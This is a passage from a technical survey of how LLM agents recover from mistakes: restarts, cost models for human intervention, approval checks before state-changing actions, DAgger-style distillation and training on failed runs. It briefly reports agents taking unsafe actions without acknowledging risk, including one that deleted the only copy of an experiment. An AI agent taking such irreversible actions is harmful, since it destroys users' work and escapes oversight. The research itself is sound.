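A restart rolls the run back to the beginning. It clears every false assumption and, if the environment can be reset, every damaged file, but it also discards all the correct work. It makes sense when starting over with the remaining steps is more likely to succeed than continuing. If the limit is 100 steps, a restart at step 10 leaves 90, while one at step 75, roughly where Lee's untested proposal would place it, leaves 25. In Shen and colleagues' test, early restarts beat continuing.

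Developers can also run several complete attempts and pick the best, as in the tests of Scout. On HotPotQA, Vasudev and colleagues estimated that always choosing the better of two attempts would raise success by 7 to 11 points, while intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail would raise it by 4 to 8. The first method takes about twice the compute and assumes a perfect judge. It also requires a sandbox, because an agent can't send a customer two versions of an email and then choose between them.

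### Comparing the expected costs

The rule from Vasudev and colleagues treats interventions as free and all failures as equally bad. It is easy to add costs. Apply $p$, $r$ and $d$ to a single error, so that $p$ is the chance that the error will last if no one steps in. Let $L$ be the loss if it lasts and $c$ the cost of stepping in. The expected costs are

$$C_{\text{wait}} = pL, \qquad C_{\text{step in}} = c + \big[p(1-r) + (1-p)d\big]L .$$

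Suppose a lasting error takes up 100 minutes of someone's time, and stepping in takes 5 minutes and fixes 30% of lasting errors. The values of $p$ below come from ReInBench, but the other numbers are only for illustration.

| Situation | $p$ | $d$ | Wait | Step in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop error, agent tolerates interruptions | 45% | 10% | 45 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Desktop error, interruptions often derail the agent | 45% | 30% | 45 minutes | 53 minutes |
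| The same agent, error still there after two steps | 62% | 30% | 62 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Web error, interruptions often derail the agent | 67% | 30% | 67 minutes | 62 minutes |

For the agent that copes badly with interruptions, the best policy on desktop tasks is to wait two steps and then intervene. The margins are small, so modest errors in $r$ or $d$ could change which policy is best.

The table leaves out the damage an agent can do while it keeps acting on its mistake. If there is a 2% chance that it will do irreversible damage equivalent to losing 1,000 minutes, waiting adds an average of 20 minutes to the time lost. In the second row, stepping in at once would then be better, provided it prevented the damage.

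### Looking ahead before acting

An agent needs less rescuing if it considers the consequences of its actions before committing to them. Wang, Wu and colleagues studied this in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), using questions that an agent answers by moving through a graph of facts from one entity to the next. Each graph contained at least one path to the answer. The model and the information stayed the same, and only the method for choosing the next move varied.

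The simplest method took the move with the best immediate score. Beam search kept the eight best partial paths, ranked by their scores so far. Lookahead simulated two steps ahead before each move. FLARE, the researchers' own method, ran 16 simulations of up to three steps and had a language model compare the resulting paths. It then made the most promising move and planned again.

The researchers also identified "traps", first moves that score well but lead away from the answer. A first error is the first step that is not on any optimal path.

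| Method | Average step of first error | Chose a trap first | Reached the answer after a first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best immediate score | 1.6 | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 2.0 | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Lookahead | 2.8 | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 3.2 | 17.8% | 29.7% |

Wang and colleagues compared recovery by the position of the first error. The first two methods rarely recovered from early errors, whereas lookahead recovered fairly consistently wherever the error occurred. Even with FLARE, about 70% of first errors led to failure. When the researchers forced a correct first move, the methods performed about equally well, and when they forced a trap, all of them failed. Much of the benefit of looking ahead therefore seems to come from avoiding bad first moves.

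Wang and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning can't replace planning. But their proofs and main experiments concern agents that choose actions by immediate scores, and a model can consider later consequences in its written reasoning. In ALFWorld, FLARE completed 77.8% of tasks, while an agent trained by reinforcement learning that reasoned before acting completed 77.4%. Most of the graph questions also needed only one to four moves.

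A fixed lookahead can miss consequences that lie just beyond it. In the worst case that Wang and colleagues construct, an agent that looks $k$ steps ahead in a task of $H$ steps loses at least

$$R_{\max}\left\lfloor \frac{H-1}{k+1} \right\rfloor,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for a single step. For 50 steps and a lookahead of three, that is 12 times the largest reward. Lookahead also requires a way to try an action without its real effects. An agent can do this in a graph or a copied file system, but it can't find out how a customer will react to an email by sending it.

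### Checking actions that change the environment

A system can ask for approval before taking such actions. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined which actions warrant approval. They used τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from simulated customers of an airline or a shop. They divided actions into those that change something, such as cancelling a booking, and those that only gather information. For each run, they counted how many more or fewer actions of each kind the agent took than in a successful reference run, then used logistic regression to predict success from the two differences.

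For Claude Sonnet 4 on airline tasks, each extra or missing state-changing action multiplied the odds of success by 0.04, enough to lower a 75% chance of success to about 11%. For information-gathering actions, the factor was 0.81, which would lower the same 75% chance to about 71%. Across three models and both domains, the factor ranged from 0.04 to 0.45 for state-changing actions and was never below 0.81 for information-gathering actions.

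Part of this difference comes from the benchmark's scoring. τ-bench compares the final database with the expected one, so an extra cancellation fails the run directly but an extra lookup doesn't. The result also doesn't show that agents first go wrong at state-changing steps. In Shen and colleagues' coding runs, the largest drop in the chance of success usually came at a read step. An agent may draw a false conclusion from what it reads and act on it several steps later, but a check just before that action can still prevent the damage.

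When the agent proposes a state-changing action, SABER has a second model restate it in plain language, with its conditions and effects, and ask the user to confirm. SABER also reminds the agent of the relevant rules before such actions and trims old confirmations from the agent's history. State-changing actions made up only 14% to 18% of steps, so the user has to answer about once every six steps.

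The table shows success rates on a version of τ-bench that Cuadron and colleagues had corrected, averaged over three runs.

| Agent's model | Airline | Airline with SABER | Shop | Shop with SABER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 58.5% | 78.2% | 66.9% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | 82.0% | 81.4% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.1% | 80.3% | 82.3% | 81.0% |

The weakest agent gained the most, but Claude did slightly worse on shop tasks. In a separate test with Qwen on airline tasks, reminders and confirmations each added about 10 points alone and about 20 together. On shop tasks, using either one alone worked slightly better than using both.

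Another language model played the customer who confirmed each action. It knew what the customer wanted and presumably read every request, whereas a busy person might approve many in a row without reading them. The gains from confirmation may therefore be smaller in practice.

The case for checking beforehand is strongest when an action can't be undone. Stepping in afterwards can't recover that part of the loss, so in the cost formula $r$ is zero for it, however quickly the monitor raises the alarm. Let $h$ be the chance that a proposed action is wrong, $s$ the share of wrong actions that a check catches, $K$ the damage and $c$ the cost of the check. Ignoring the cost of wrongly blocking a good action, the check is worthwhile if

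$$h\,s\,K > c .$$

Suppose that 2% of proposed actions are wrong and a one-minute check catches 80% of them. If a wrong action does irreversible damage as bad as losing 1,000 minutes, each check saves 16 minutes on average. If someone could undo the action in 10 minutes, the check would take a minute and save only about 10 seconds on average, so it would be better to let the agent act and repair any mistakes later.

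This favours checking irreversible actions rather than every action that changes something, but the system has to recognise which actions are irreversible. In τ-bench, a tool's name shows what it does, but on a command line the same command can delete a temporary file or the only copy of an experiment. Among the 65 unsafe actions that Rahman and colleagues found, the agent acknowledged no risk in 97%, and a search for suspicious text patterns missed 77%. A check that relies on the agent to ask for approval, or on a list of dangerous commands, would have let most of them through.

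## Training agents on the situations they themselves reach

Checks and interventions limit the damage from an agent's mistakes but don't make those mistakes less likely. Developers can also train the agent on the situations its own mistakes lead to. DAgger adds these situations, which behaviour cloning leaves out, to the training data. Since 2025, several groups have adapted DAgger to language agents.

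### How DAgger works

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, alternates between collecting runs and training. Each round has four steps:

1. A mixture of expert and student attempts the training tasks. At each step the expert acts with probability $\beta_i$, and otherwise the student acts.
2. In every situation $s$ that the run reaches, the expert gives the action $a_E$ it would take, even if the student is the one acting.
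3. The developers add the pairs $(s, a_E)$ to the data from all earlier rounds.
4. They retrain the student to copy the expert's answers, then lower $\beta_i$ so that the student acts more often in the next round.

In symbols, the policy that acts in round $i$ and the growing dataset are

$$\mu_i = \beta_i\,\pi_E + (1-\beta_i)\,\pi_{\theta_i}, \qquad \mathcal{D}_{i+1} = \mathcal{D}_i \cup \{(s, a_E) : s \text{ reached by } \mu_i\}.$$

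Suppose the student is searching for a flight and selects the address bar instead of the departure field. The run continues from there, and the expert's next answer might be to click on the departure field. If the student types "SEA" into the address bar anyway, the expert answers again, this time for a page with the airport code in the wrong place. The student then trains on both answers.

Ross and colleagues first tried this on a racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert. Each round also adds data, so a better student might simply have seen more labels. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) separates the two explanations for a robot that retrieves objects from a pile:

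| Number of expert labels | Who reached the situations | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 26,373 | Expert | 66.7% |
| 26,373 | Student | 87.8% |
| 111,555 | Expert | 78.8% |
| 111,555 | Expert, then student in three DAgger rounds | 90.7% |

Quadrupling the number of labels in the expert's situations added 12 percentage points, while keeping the original number but moving the labels to the student's situations added 21.

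Language agents can be trained with almost the same procedure. In *CarryOn* (2026), a student attempts office and phone-app tasks, and a teacher (the usual name for the expert in this work) responds to every context the student reaches, including those in failed runs.

### Whose situations and whose actions

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, classify training methods by who generated the runs. DAgger doesn't fit neatly into that scheme, because the student helps to generate the runs but the expert supplies the actions to learn. Li and colleagues treat these as separate choices. In their account, each method increases the average of

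$$w(s,a)\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

and the methods differ in where the situations $s$ come from, where the actions $a$ come from, and how much weight $w$ each action gets.

| Method | Situations | Actions | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Expert's | Expert's | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning | Student's | Student's | How much better the attempt scored than expected |
| On-policy distillation | Student's | Student's | $\log \pi_E(a \mid s) - \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ |
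| DAgger | Mixture's | Expert's | 1 |

In on-policy distillation, the student model attempts the task and the teacher model scores every token the student writes. Each token's weight is the log of the teacher's probability for it divided by the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the weight is $\log 0.1 \approx -2.3$, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 80%, the weight is about $+0.5$. Scoring every token is much more informative than giving one score for a whole run, but it requires the teacher's probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

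*Learning from Teacher Continuations at Student States* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes another, less obvious limitation of grading. Even if the teacher would have written something else, it goes on to grade what the student wrote next, so the run never shows what would have followed from the correction. In the flight search, a teacher could mark down every letter of "SEA" without the student ever seeing a click on the departure field. Reinforcement learning has a similar problem, because it can only reward a repair that the student sometimes makes by itself.

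### Handing the run to an expert

Lauffer and colleagues have an expert model repair the student's runs. In their method, on-policy expert corrections, the student starts each software run and Claude 3.7 Sonnet finishes it. They train only on runs that pass the tests and contain no long loops. They also mask the student's steps, so the student reads those steps as history but learns to copy only Claude's.

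DAgger often doesn't carry out the expert's answers, so tests can't check them. Here, tests check the expert's whole continuation, but the data is only partly on-policy because every situation after the handover depends on Claude's actions.

The table shows how a student with 32 billion parameters did on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs.

| Additional training | Problems solved |
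|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 handover runs and 961 expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 handover runs and 2,000 expert runs | 40.0% |
| Handover and expert runs, no masking | 31.8% |
| Handover and expert runs, no loop filter | 36.4% |

The 36.0% and 40.0% models trained on almost the same number of runs, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. The gap is 20 problems, and each success rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so this comparison alone is weak evidence. Differences in test setup can change a score by about as much. Another model, trained on about 5,000 expert runs, solved 40.2% of problems according to its makers but 36.4% when Lauffer and colleagues tested it.

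Masking accounted for nearly all of the gain. This makes sense because many of these runs passed only after Claude rescued them, and without masking the student also learns to copy the steps that made the rescue necessary. In the yamllint example, that would mean learning to reread the same files. But a student with 7 billion parameters solved 17% of a smaller benchmark with or without masking, so this explanation may be incomplete.

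The loop filter removed only 45 runs, or 3.6% of the data, yet leaving those runs in lowered the larger model's score by 3.6 points. The smaller model scored 11% with the loops left in, below the 13.3% it scored before this training.

Lauffer and colleagues also compared early and late handovers. They made three training sets, each with 372 handover runs and 372 expert runs:

| Turn of handover | Problems solved |
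|---|---|
| 0–6 | 31.0% |
| 7–15 | 32.4% |
| 16–30 | 32.6% |

They conclude that later handovers help more, which would fit the idea that students need practice in situations far from the expert's. But the best and worst sets differ by only eight problems out of 500, and the untrained student already solved 31.2%. The sets were probably too small to show an effect of timing.

It's also unclear whether the student learned to escape its own loops. Among failures without a patch, GPT-5 classified 53.7% as loops after the best handover training and 50.0% after training on expert runs alone, compared with 58.0% before either kind of training.

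### Mixing student and teacher step by step

Li and colleagues stay closer to the original DAgger. With their 4- and 8-billion-parameter students and a larger teacher, they tested two ways of sharing control:

- In the step-level version, the teacher takes each step with probability $\beta$, which is 100% in the first round, 80% in the second and 60% in the last three.
- In the run-level version, the student takes up to 40 steps and the teacher then finishes the run.

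In both versions, the teacher answers in every situation the run reaches, including those where the student acts. Each round uses 512 tasks, and the researchers discard runs that end without a valid patch. The table shows results on 466 of the SWE-bench Verified problems.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Behaviour cloning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
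| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Run-level mixing | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Step-level mixing | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Step-level mixing beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 and 3.6 points. This is the fairest comparison in the table, because both methods used the same number of rounds and tasks. The cloned model trained on only 684 runs, but when Li and colleagues matched the amount of data, step-level mixing still reached 26% on a subset of 100 problems, while cloning peaked at 20%. Reinforcement learning used a smaller set of 293 tasks, so its poor result is weaker evidence against the method.

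Distillation also started slowly. After about 3,000 training samples, the distilled student solved 13% of the 100 problems, compared with 20% for either kind of mixing. Li and colleagues attribute this to a cold start, in which a weak student's early runs soon go too wrong to recover and the teacher is left grading them.

With this schedule, the step-level student took only about 28% of the steps, assuming similar run lengths in each round. Even in the last three rounds, its chance of taking any given five steps in a row was $0.4^5$, or about 1%. The training data therefore contained almost no long derailments, yet this version did better than the one that let the student act alone for 40 steps. One possible reason is that small errors are the most useful to practise on. Another is that the teacher's answers get worse after a long stretch of student steps.

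Li and colleagues also checked whether mixing reduced covariate shift, measured by the reverse KL divergence between student and teacher. This divergence rose to about 0.126 late in cloning but stayed near 0.10 with both kinds of mixing. With on-policy distillation, it was still about 0.126 after 3,000 samples, even though that method trains directly on this kind of divergence.

This is consistent with mixing having reduced the shift, but there are other possible explanations. Each model's score comes from its own runs, so a low score could mean that the student agrees more with the teacher or that it reaches easier situations. *ATOD* (2026), which measured the gap between teacher and student at each turn, warns that a small gap late in a run doesn't necessarily mean the student has learned. After a long faulty history, the two models could agree on a bad action.

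### When the student's history misleads the teacher

DAgger assumes that the expert teacher can choose the right action in any situation the student reaches. A language model acting as the teacher may be unable to, because the student's history can be as unfamiliar to the teacher as the teacher's would be to the student. That history may also contain false statements that the teacher treats as true.

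*O$^2$PD* (2026) tested how well a teacher model could continue a student model's partial solutions to school and competition mathematics problems. Working alone, the teacher solved 85.8% of the problems and the student 73.8%. The teacher's accuracy fell when it had to continue from the student's partial solution, and it fell further the longer that partial solution was. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that accuracy fell markedly when the student's attempt was heading for a wrong answer. The difficulty of the problems alone can't explain this, because accuracy fell as the teacher continued from later points in the same failed attempt.

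Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*, call this the prefix trap. Let $d_t$ be the distribution of histories that the student reaches at step $t$, and $\rho_t$ the distribution used in training. The gap between the ideal training objective and the actual one is at most

$$\sum_t \Big( 2B\,\mathrm{TV}(d_t, \rho_t) + \mathbb{E}_{\rho_t}[\epsilon_t] \Big),$$

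where $B$ is the largest possible loss, $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation distance, and $\epsilon_t$ is the error from using the teacher's answer in place of the ideal one. Training on the student's histories makes the distance zero but may increase the teacher's error. Training on the teacher's histories does the opposite.

For example, take $B = 1$ and a teacher error of 0.05 on the teacher's own histories. Early in a run, the distance might be 0.1 and the teacher's error on the student's histories might also be 0.05. The bound for that step is 0.05 with the student's histories and 0.25 with the teacher's. Late in the run, the distance might be 0.3 and the teacher's error on the student's histories 0.8. The bound is then 0.8 with the student's histories and 0.65 with the teacher's. These are only upper limits, so a smaller bound doesn't guarantee a better student.

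Liao and colleagues' method, ReOPD, replays the teacher's recorded histories up to a chosen step, where the student writes one action and the teacher grades it. The action is never carried out, so training needs no live environment, and it is at least four times faster per run than ordinary on-policy distillation. The chance of choosing step $t$ is proportional to $0.6^t$, so in a long run 78% of the practice is on the first three steps and less than 1% is on steps after the tenth.

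| Task | Student | Teacher | Teacher's score | On-policy distillation | ReOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4B | 4B | 55.5% | 55.1% | 57.2% |
| Mathematics | 4B | 8B | 49.9% | 51.0% | 53.7% |
| Mathematics | 4B | 30B | 62.7% | 51.1% | 52.5% |
| Mathematics | 8B | 30B | 62.7% | 56.5% | 56.8% |
| Search | 4B | 4B | 40.4% | 40.6% | 40.5% |
| Search | 4B | 8B | 41.0% | 39.1% | 39.0% |

In Liao and colleagues' mathematics results, the 4B student gained most from the lowest-scoring teacher and least from the highest-scoring one. These scores don't show what the paper says, that gains are largest when the gap between teacher and student is wide. Teacher and student can also differ in style, which the scores don't measure.

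A separate experiment supports their theory better. They kept the 8B teacher as the grader and changed which model wrote the histories. The student learned most from histories the teacher had written and did worse with those from a stronger model. The stronger model's histories presumably contained fewer mistakes, so the difference came from how familiar the histories were to the grader.

Mathematics runs use at most 16 tool calls, and search runs at most 4. In *Collect for Coverage, Replay with Evidence*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) tried ReOPD on software repairs of up to 150 turns. It raised a student's success rate only from 53.2% to 53.9%, while ordinary on-policy distillation reached 56.3%. Replaying all steps with equal frequency gave 53.7%, so the emphasis on early steps was probably not the main problem. On long tasks, students seem to need histories that contain their own mistakes.

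### Letting the teacher write the whole action

The teacher can make mistakes because of the student's earlier steps or because of what the student has already written in the current step. *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* separates these two causes by independently varying which model produced the history and which writes the current action. The teacher, a copy of the student's original model given written hints about the task, supplied the target for each token in every case. The table gives success rates for a 14-billion-parameter student on data questions (ToolQA), office work (OfficeBench), household tasks (ALFWorld) and shopping (WebShop).

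| History | Current action | ToolQA | OfficeBench | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's | Teacher's | 84.9% | 75.2% | 72.1% | 75.6% |
| Student's | Teacher's | 85.2% | 77.5% | 74.5% | 79.4% |
| Teacher's | Student's | 84.3% | 74.8% | 72.6% | 76.0% |
| Student's | Student's | 79.1% | 70.9% | 67.8% | 67.9% |

Across three models and four benchmarks, combining the student's history with the teacher's action gave the highest success rate in 10 of 12 cases. Taking both the history and the action from the student, as on-policy distillation does, gave the lowest in all 12.

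The student's histories give the teacher far more errors to correct. For the 14B model, 82.7% of them contained an unrepaired error, compared with 14.0% of the teacher's. According to the language models that labelled these cases, the teacher noticed 80.7% of the errors in the student's histories and dealt properly with 84.5% of those. About 56% of the training examples that used the student's histories therefore showed a sensible response to an error, compared with about 11% of those that used the teacher's. In another 16% of the examples that used the student's histories, the teacher missed the error and carried on, and the student learned to do the same.

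The teacher did worse when it had to finish an action that the student had begun. Given the same faulty histories, it acted appropriately 83.8% of the time when it wrote the whole action, 76.0% when it had to follow the student's reasoning, and 60.2% when the student had also written half of the command.

This helps to reconcile the conflicting results. ReOPD replaces the student's histories with the teacher's but still has the student write the action, and in the table, this works better than using the student for both. But the student's histories are harmful only when the student also writes the action, and they usually help when the teacher writes it.

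Fully student-written examples can still be useful in small amounts. For the 14B model, an equal mixture of all four types beat the best single type by 0.5 to 3.3 points. Results improved further when most of the fully teacher-written examples came early in training and most of the fully student-written ones came late.

In Wang and colleagues' method, OLIVE, the student acts for 5 or 10 turns, the teacher takes over for up to 5 turns, and the student learns to copy the teacher's part. The table shows success rates for a student with 1.7 billion parameters and a teacher with 32 billion.

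| Task | Before training | On-policy distillation | OLIVE | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 19.4% | 22.3% | 40.0% | 52.1% |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 0.1% | 0.0% | 7.5% | 15.6% |
| TextCraft (crafting items) | 23.0% | 29.5% | 55.3% | 85.5% |
| BabyAI (following instructions in a grid) | 38.3% | 43.1% | 67.5% | 83.3% |
| SearchQA (questions with search) | 30.5% | 29.6% | 39.1% | 55.1% |

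The value of demonstrations was clearest on ScienceWorld. The student almost never succeeded there, so grading its attempts taught it nothing useful. It could still learn from watching the teacher continue them. OLIVE's lead over other methods that give the teacher some control was smaller, and one of them scored slightly higher on BabyAI.

OLIVE also collects new student histories throughout training, because old ones go out of date. *Teaching a Moving Student* (2026) found that after 40 training steps, a student was less likely to produce 99% of the partial answers it had written at the start. Lauffer and colleagues collected their handover runs from a fixed student, but they suggest repeating the collection as the student improves.

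This only helps if the teacher knows how to continue from the student's work so far. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) trains the teacher first, rewarding it for reaching correct answers from a student's partial solutions. On mathematics, students learned more from this teacher than from an ordinary one.

Hou and colleagues instead skip examples on which the teacher seems unsure. For a student response of $L$ tokens, they take the teacher's highest next-token probability at each position and average it:

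$$P_T = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \max_v \pi_T(v \mid h, y_{<j}),$$

where $h$ is the history, $y_{<j}$ the response so far and $v$ any possible next token. They discard the examples with the lowest averages in each batch. A teacher can still be confident and wrong, especially if it has accepted a false statement in the history.

Their full method combines this filter with two other changes. The student starts runs that the teacher finishes, and a language model reads each finished run and picks the steps most worth practising. On software repairs, the method reached 59.5%, compared with 56.3% for ordinary on-policy distillation and 57.7% for a version that trains on one random step from each run. It took 45% less time than the one-step version. These results don't show how much each of the three changes contributed.

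### What small agents can show about frontier models

Nearly all of these students have between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters, and they solve far fewer problems than the strongest current agents. Because the models are small, a team can train many copies from the same starting point and change only who produced the histories or the actions, which shows the effect of that change. The results are broadly the same for robots, household simulations, office work and shopping. Larger agents would therefore plausibly also benefit from expert demonstrations in the situations they reach themselves, but the size of the benefit could be very different.

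One obstacle is finding an expert. Claude could help a 32-billion-parameter student recover, but the strongest available model has no stronger model to help it. A copy of that model, given extra hints, might serve as the expert, as in *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy*.

An automatic score can also take over part of the expert's role. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (*LLM4Cov*, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write test programs for chip designs, using a simulator to measure how much of each design a program exercised. At first, a teacher model repaired the student's drafts, and training on these repairs worked better than training on the teacher's own drafts and repairs. Later, the student repaired its own drafts, and training kept only the repairs that raised the simulator's score. The student passed 67.0% of the tasks after the first stage and 69.2% after the second, compared with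 63.9% for its teacher. Most agent tasks have no score this reliable for each step.

The ranking of methods could also change with the student's ability. The reinforcement learning method that Li and colleagues tested compares eight attempts at the same task, so the student learns nothing from a task when all eight have the same result. Their 4B student succeeded on 5% of tasks held back from training. If all tasks were equally hard, a student with that success rate would fail all eight attempts about two thirds of the time. At a 50% success rate, all eight would have the same result less than 1% of the time. A method that barely helps a weak student might therefore work well for a strong one. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on situations it reaches itself, so an agent that has already had a lot of it may gain less from DAgger.

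Strong agents make fewer mistakes, so developers would have to collect more runs to find situations worth correcting. Their mistakes may also be harder for a teacher to notice. In *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy*, using the student for both history and action did worse than having the teacher write the action, by 10.2 points for an 8B model and 7.7 points for a 14B one. Two models are too few to tell whether the gap keeps shrinking as models grow.

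Software benchmarks also measure good behaviour incompletely, because they mostly check whether the final patch passes its tests. In one run collected by Rahman and colleagues, the agent deleted the only copy of an experiment. A filter based on passing tests would keep that run, and if the expert had deleted the experiment, the student would learn to do the same.

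## Training agents to repair their own failures

Developers often train agents on a stronger model's successful runs, which contain few repairs. Strong models rarely make the simple mistakes that small models make, and discarding the failed runs removes many of their serious mistakes. In *TermiGen*, Zhu, Nie and colleagues (2026) had a language model inspect 50 ordinary runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 on command-line tasks. About half of the errors were missing final checks, and about 19% were misreadings of the situation. Claude rarely called a tool that didn't exist, so a student model trained on these runs would see few examples of how to recover from that mistake.

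Lauffer and colleagues handed the student's run to an expert partway through, which added some repairs to the training data. Developers can also insert errors on purpose, have a stronger model repair an agent's failed runs, or let the agent attempt its own repairs and reward those that pass a test.

### Errors inserted on purpose

In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) inserted tool failures into recorded runs from ToolBench, a collection of tasks that involve calling online services. GPT-5 then rewrote each run from the failure onwards to include a repair, such as retrying after a pause or switching tools. The researchers fine-tuned four models on more than 50,000 of these runs, giving extra weight to the repair steps. They also added a lookup system that matches each new error during a run to the most similar of about 55 stored examples and applies that example's repair.

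The table shows the share of failures from which each model recovered.

| Model | Trained on successful runs only | PALADIN without lookup | PALADIN with lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 32.8% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 33.5% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 51.4% | 81.2% | 96.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.2% | 48.6% | 79.8% |

Training alone helped three of the models a great deal, but Llama's whole gain came from the lookup. GPT-5 both simulated the tools and graded the results. Its guidelines listed acceptable repairs, which probably favours a system that looks repairs up. Many of these failures come with an explicit message, such as "404 Not Found", so the agent doesn't have to work out that something has gone wrong.

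Zhu and colleagues had the agent itself make mistakes, rather than making its tools fail. At each step of a command-line task, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make a plausible mistake with 20% probability, and otherwise to advance the task and repair any error it had just made. Runs averaged 25.5 steps, so a typical run contained about five planned mistakes. In one run, the agent ran a logic solver on a file of password rules and got an error about the symbol ">=". It worked out that the file declared a type of logic without integer comparisons, then reran the solver with a different type.

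A student model with 32 billion parameters solved 25.0% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 1.0 after training on 800 of these runs, compared with 21.8% after training on 800 ordinary ones. It solved only 22.5% when a language model made up the command output in the training runs instead of a real computer producing it. About a quarter of the simulated runs that the researchers checked contained false output. This is another reason to be cautious about PALADIN, which also relied on simulated tools.

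Training on runs that failed their final tests as well as successful ones raised the score from 25.0% to 31.3%. Zhu and colleagues point out that a failed run may still contain good repairs of particular errors, and that successful runs tend to come from easier tasks. But the set that included failed runs was also larger (3,291 runs versus 2,040), so the gain may partly come from having more data.

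They don't mention masking the planned mistakes during training, the way Lauffer and colleagues masked the student's steps. Without masking, the student would also have learned to make those mistakes.

Inserted mistakes also tend to be easy to notice. In TermiGen, a second model checked each one and rejected any that wouldn't produce informative feedback. This gives the agent clear examples to learn from, but it leaves out mistakes like the missing filter in a data analysis, where every later command runs without an error.

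### Mistakes that agents really make

*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate desktop programs through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. It compared the errors in existing training data with those in 1,500 runs by 12 agents. The training data mostly contained low-level slips that were visible at once, such as a click with no effect. The agents' own failures more often involved planning or misjudging progress, and some became visible only several steps later.

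The researchers built a benchmark, GUI-RobustEval, in which an agent takes over a run that has already gone wrong. Its 1,216 test cases measure separately whether the agent recognises the error and whether it completes the task. GPT-5.1 recognised about 34% of errors, both alone and when paired with a small model that finds where to click. When it took over one step after the mistake, it completed 16.5% of tasks alone and 44.2% with the small model. Recognising an error is therefore of limited use if the agent can't carry out the repair.

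To produce training data, Bu and colleagues built a tree of runs for each task. To find new mistakes, they restarted successful branches from points where the agent's next action was often wrong. On failed branches, one model located the mistake and wrote advice based on neighbouring branches, which an agent then followed from the faulty state. The training examples include earlier mistakes as history, but the model being trained learns to copy only the steps that other models judged correct.

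Each row in the table shows the same 7-billion-parameter model trained on 100,000 steps. OSWorld is a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks that start from a clean state.

| Training data | Recognised the error | Completed the task after an error | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human steps, no repairs | 15.6% | 10.4% | 15.3% |
| 90% human steps, 10% repairs of human mistakes | 17.2% | 11.5% | 16.1% |
| 90% human steps, 10% repairs of agents' mistakes | 26.6% | 19.5% | 18.8% |
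| 90% agents' steps, 10% repairs of agents' mistakes | 32.1% | 22.1% | 21.4% |

The second and third rows differ in only a tenth of the data, yet the model in the third row recognised many more errors. This supports training on mistakes that agents really make, but people wrote the repairs in one row and models wrote them in the other, which may also have contributed to the difference. The mistakes came from three other agents, not from the student itself.

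Too much repair data lowered the OSWorld score, which fell to 14.8% when repairs made up 30% of the training steps. That was worse than training with no repairs. Bu and colleagues also found that their trained agents sometimes wasted steps checking for errors. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 steps, 10% of them repairs, scored 47.4% on OSWorld. On GUI-RobustEval, it completed 41.8% of tasks when it took control one step after the mistake and 33.2% when it took control five steps after.

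### How ReTerm works

Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ReTerm*, trained a model on its own failures, first with a teacher's repairs and then with its own. The model was Qwen3.5-9B, which has nine billion parameters, and the tasks were on the command line. The method has five stages:

1. The model attempts each task several times inside a virtual machine. After each attempt, the system saves the state of the machine and then runs the task's tests. Saving first ensures that the tests can't alter the saved state. The researchers keep only the failed attempts.
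2. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, continues from the saved state. It can read the failed attempt and knows that it failed, but it doesn't see the test results. Its instructions are to inspect what the attempt left behind, reread the task, diagnose the failure, and decide what to keep, repair or discard.
3. Filters remove continuations that fail the tests, contain badly formed tool calls, break an explicit rule of the task or repeat a failing command without changing anything. About 10,000 remain.
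4. The original model trains on about 6,000 of these. It reads its own failed attempt as history but learns to copy only the teacher's part.
5. Reinforcement learning begins. In each round, the model makes 16 attempts at each of eight tasks from a clean start. If any of the 16 fail, the system adds one of the failures to a queue. It also takes two failures from the queue, newest first, and the model makes 16 independent attempts to repair each one.

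The queue lets training continue when a round produces few failures. When it is full, it drops the oldest failures, because the model may no longer make those mistakes.

An attempt gets a reward $R_i$ of 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't. Training then compares it with the other attempts in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R) + \delta}.$$

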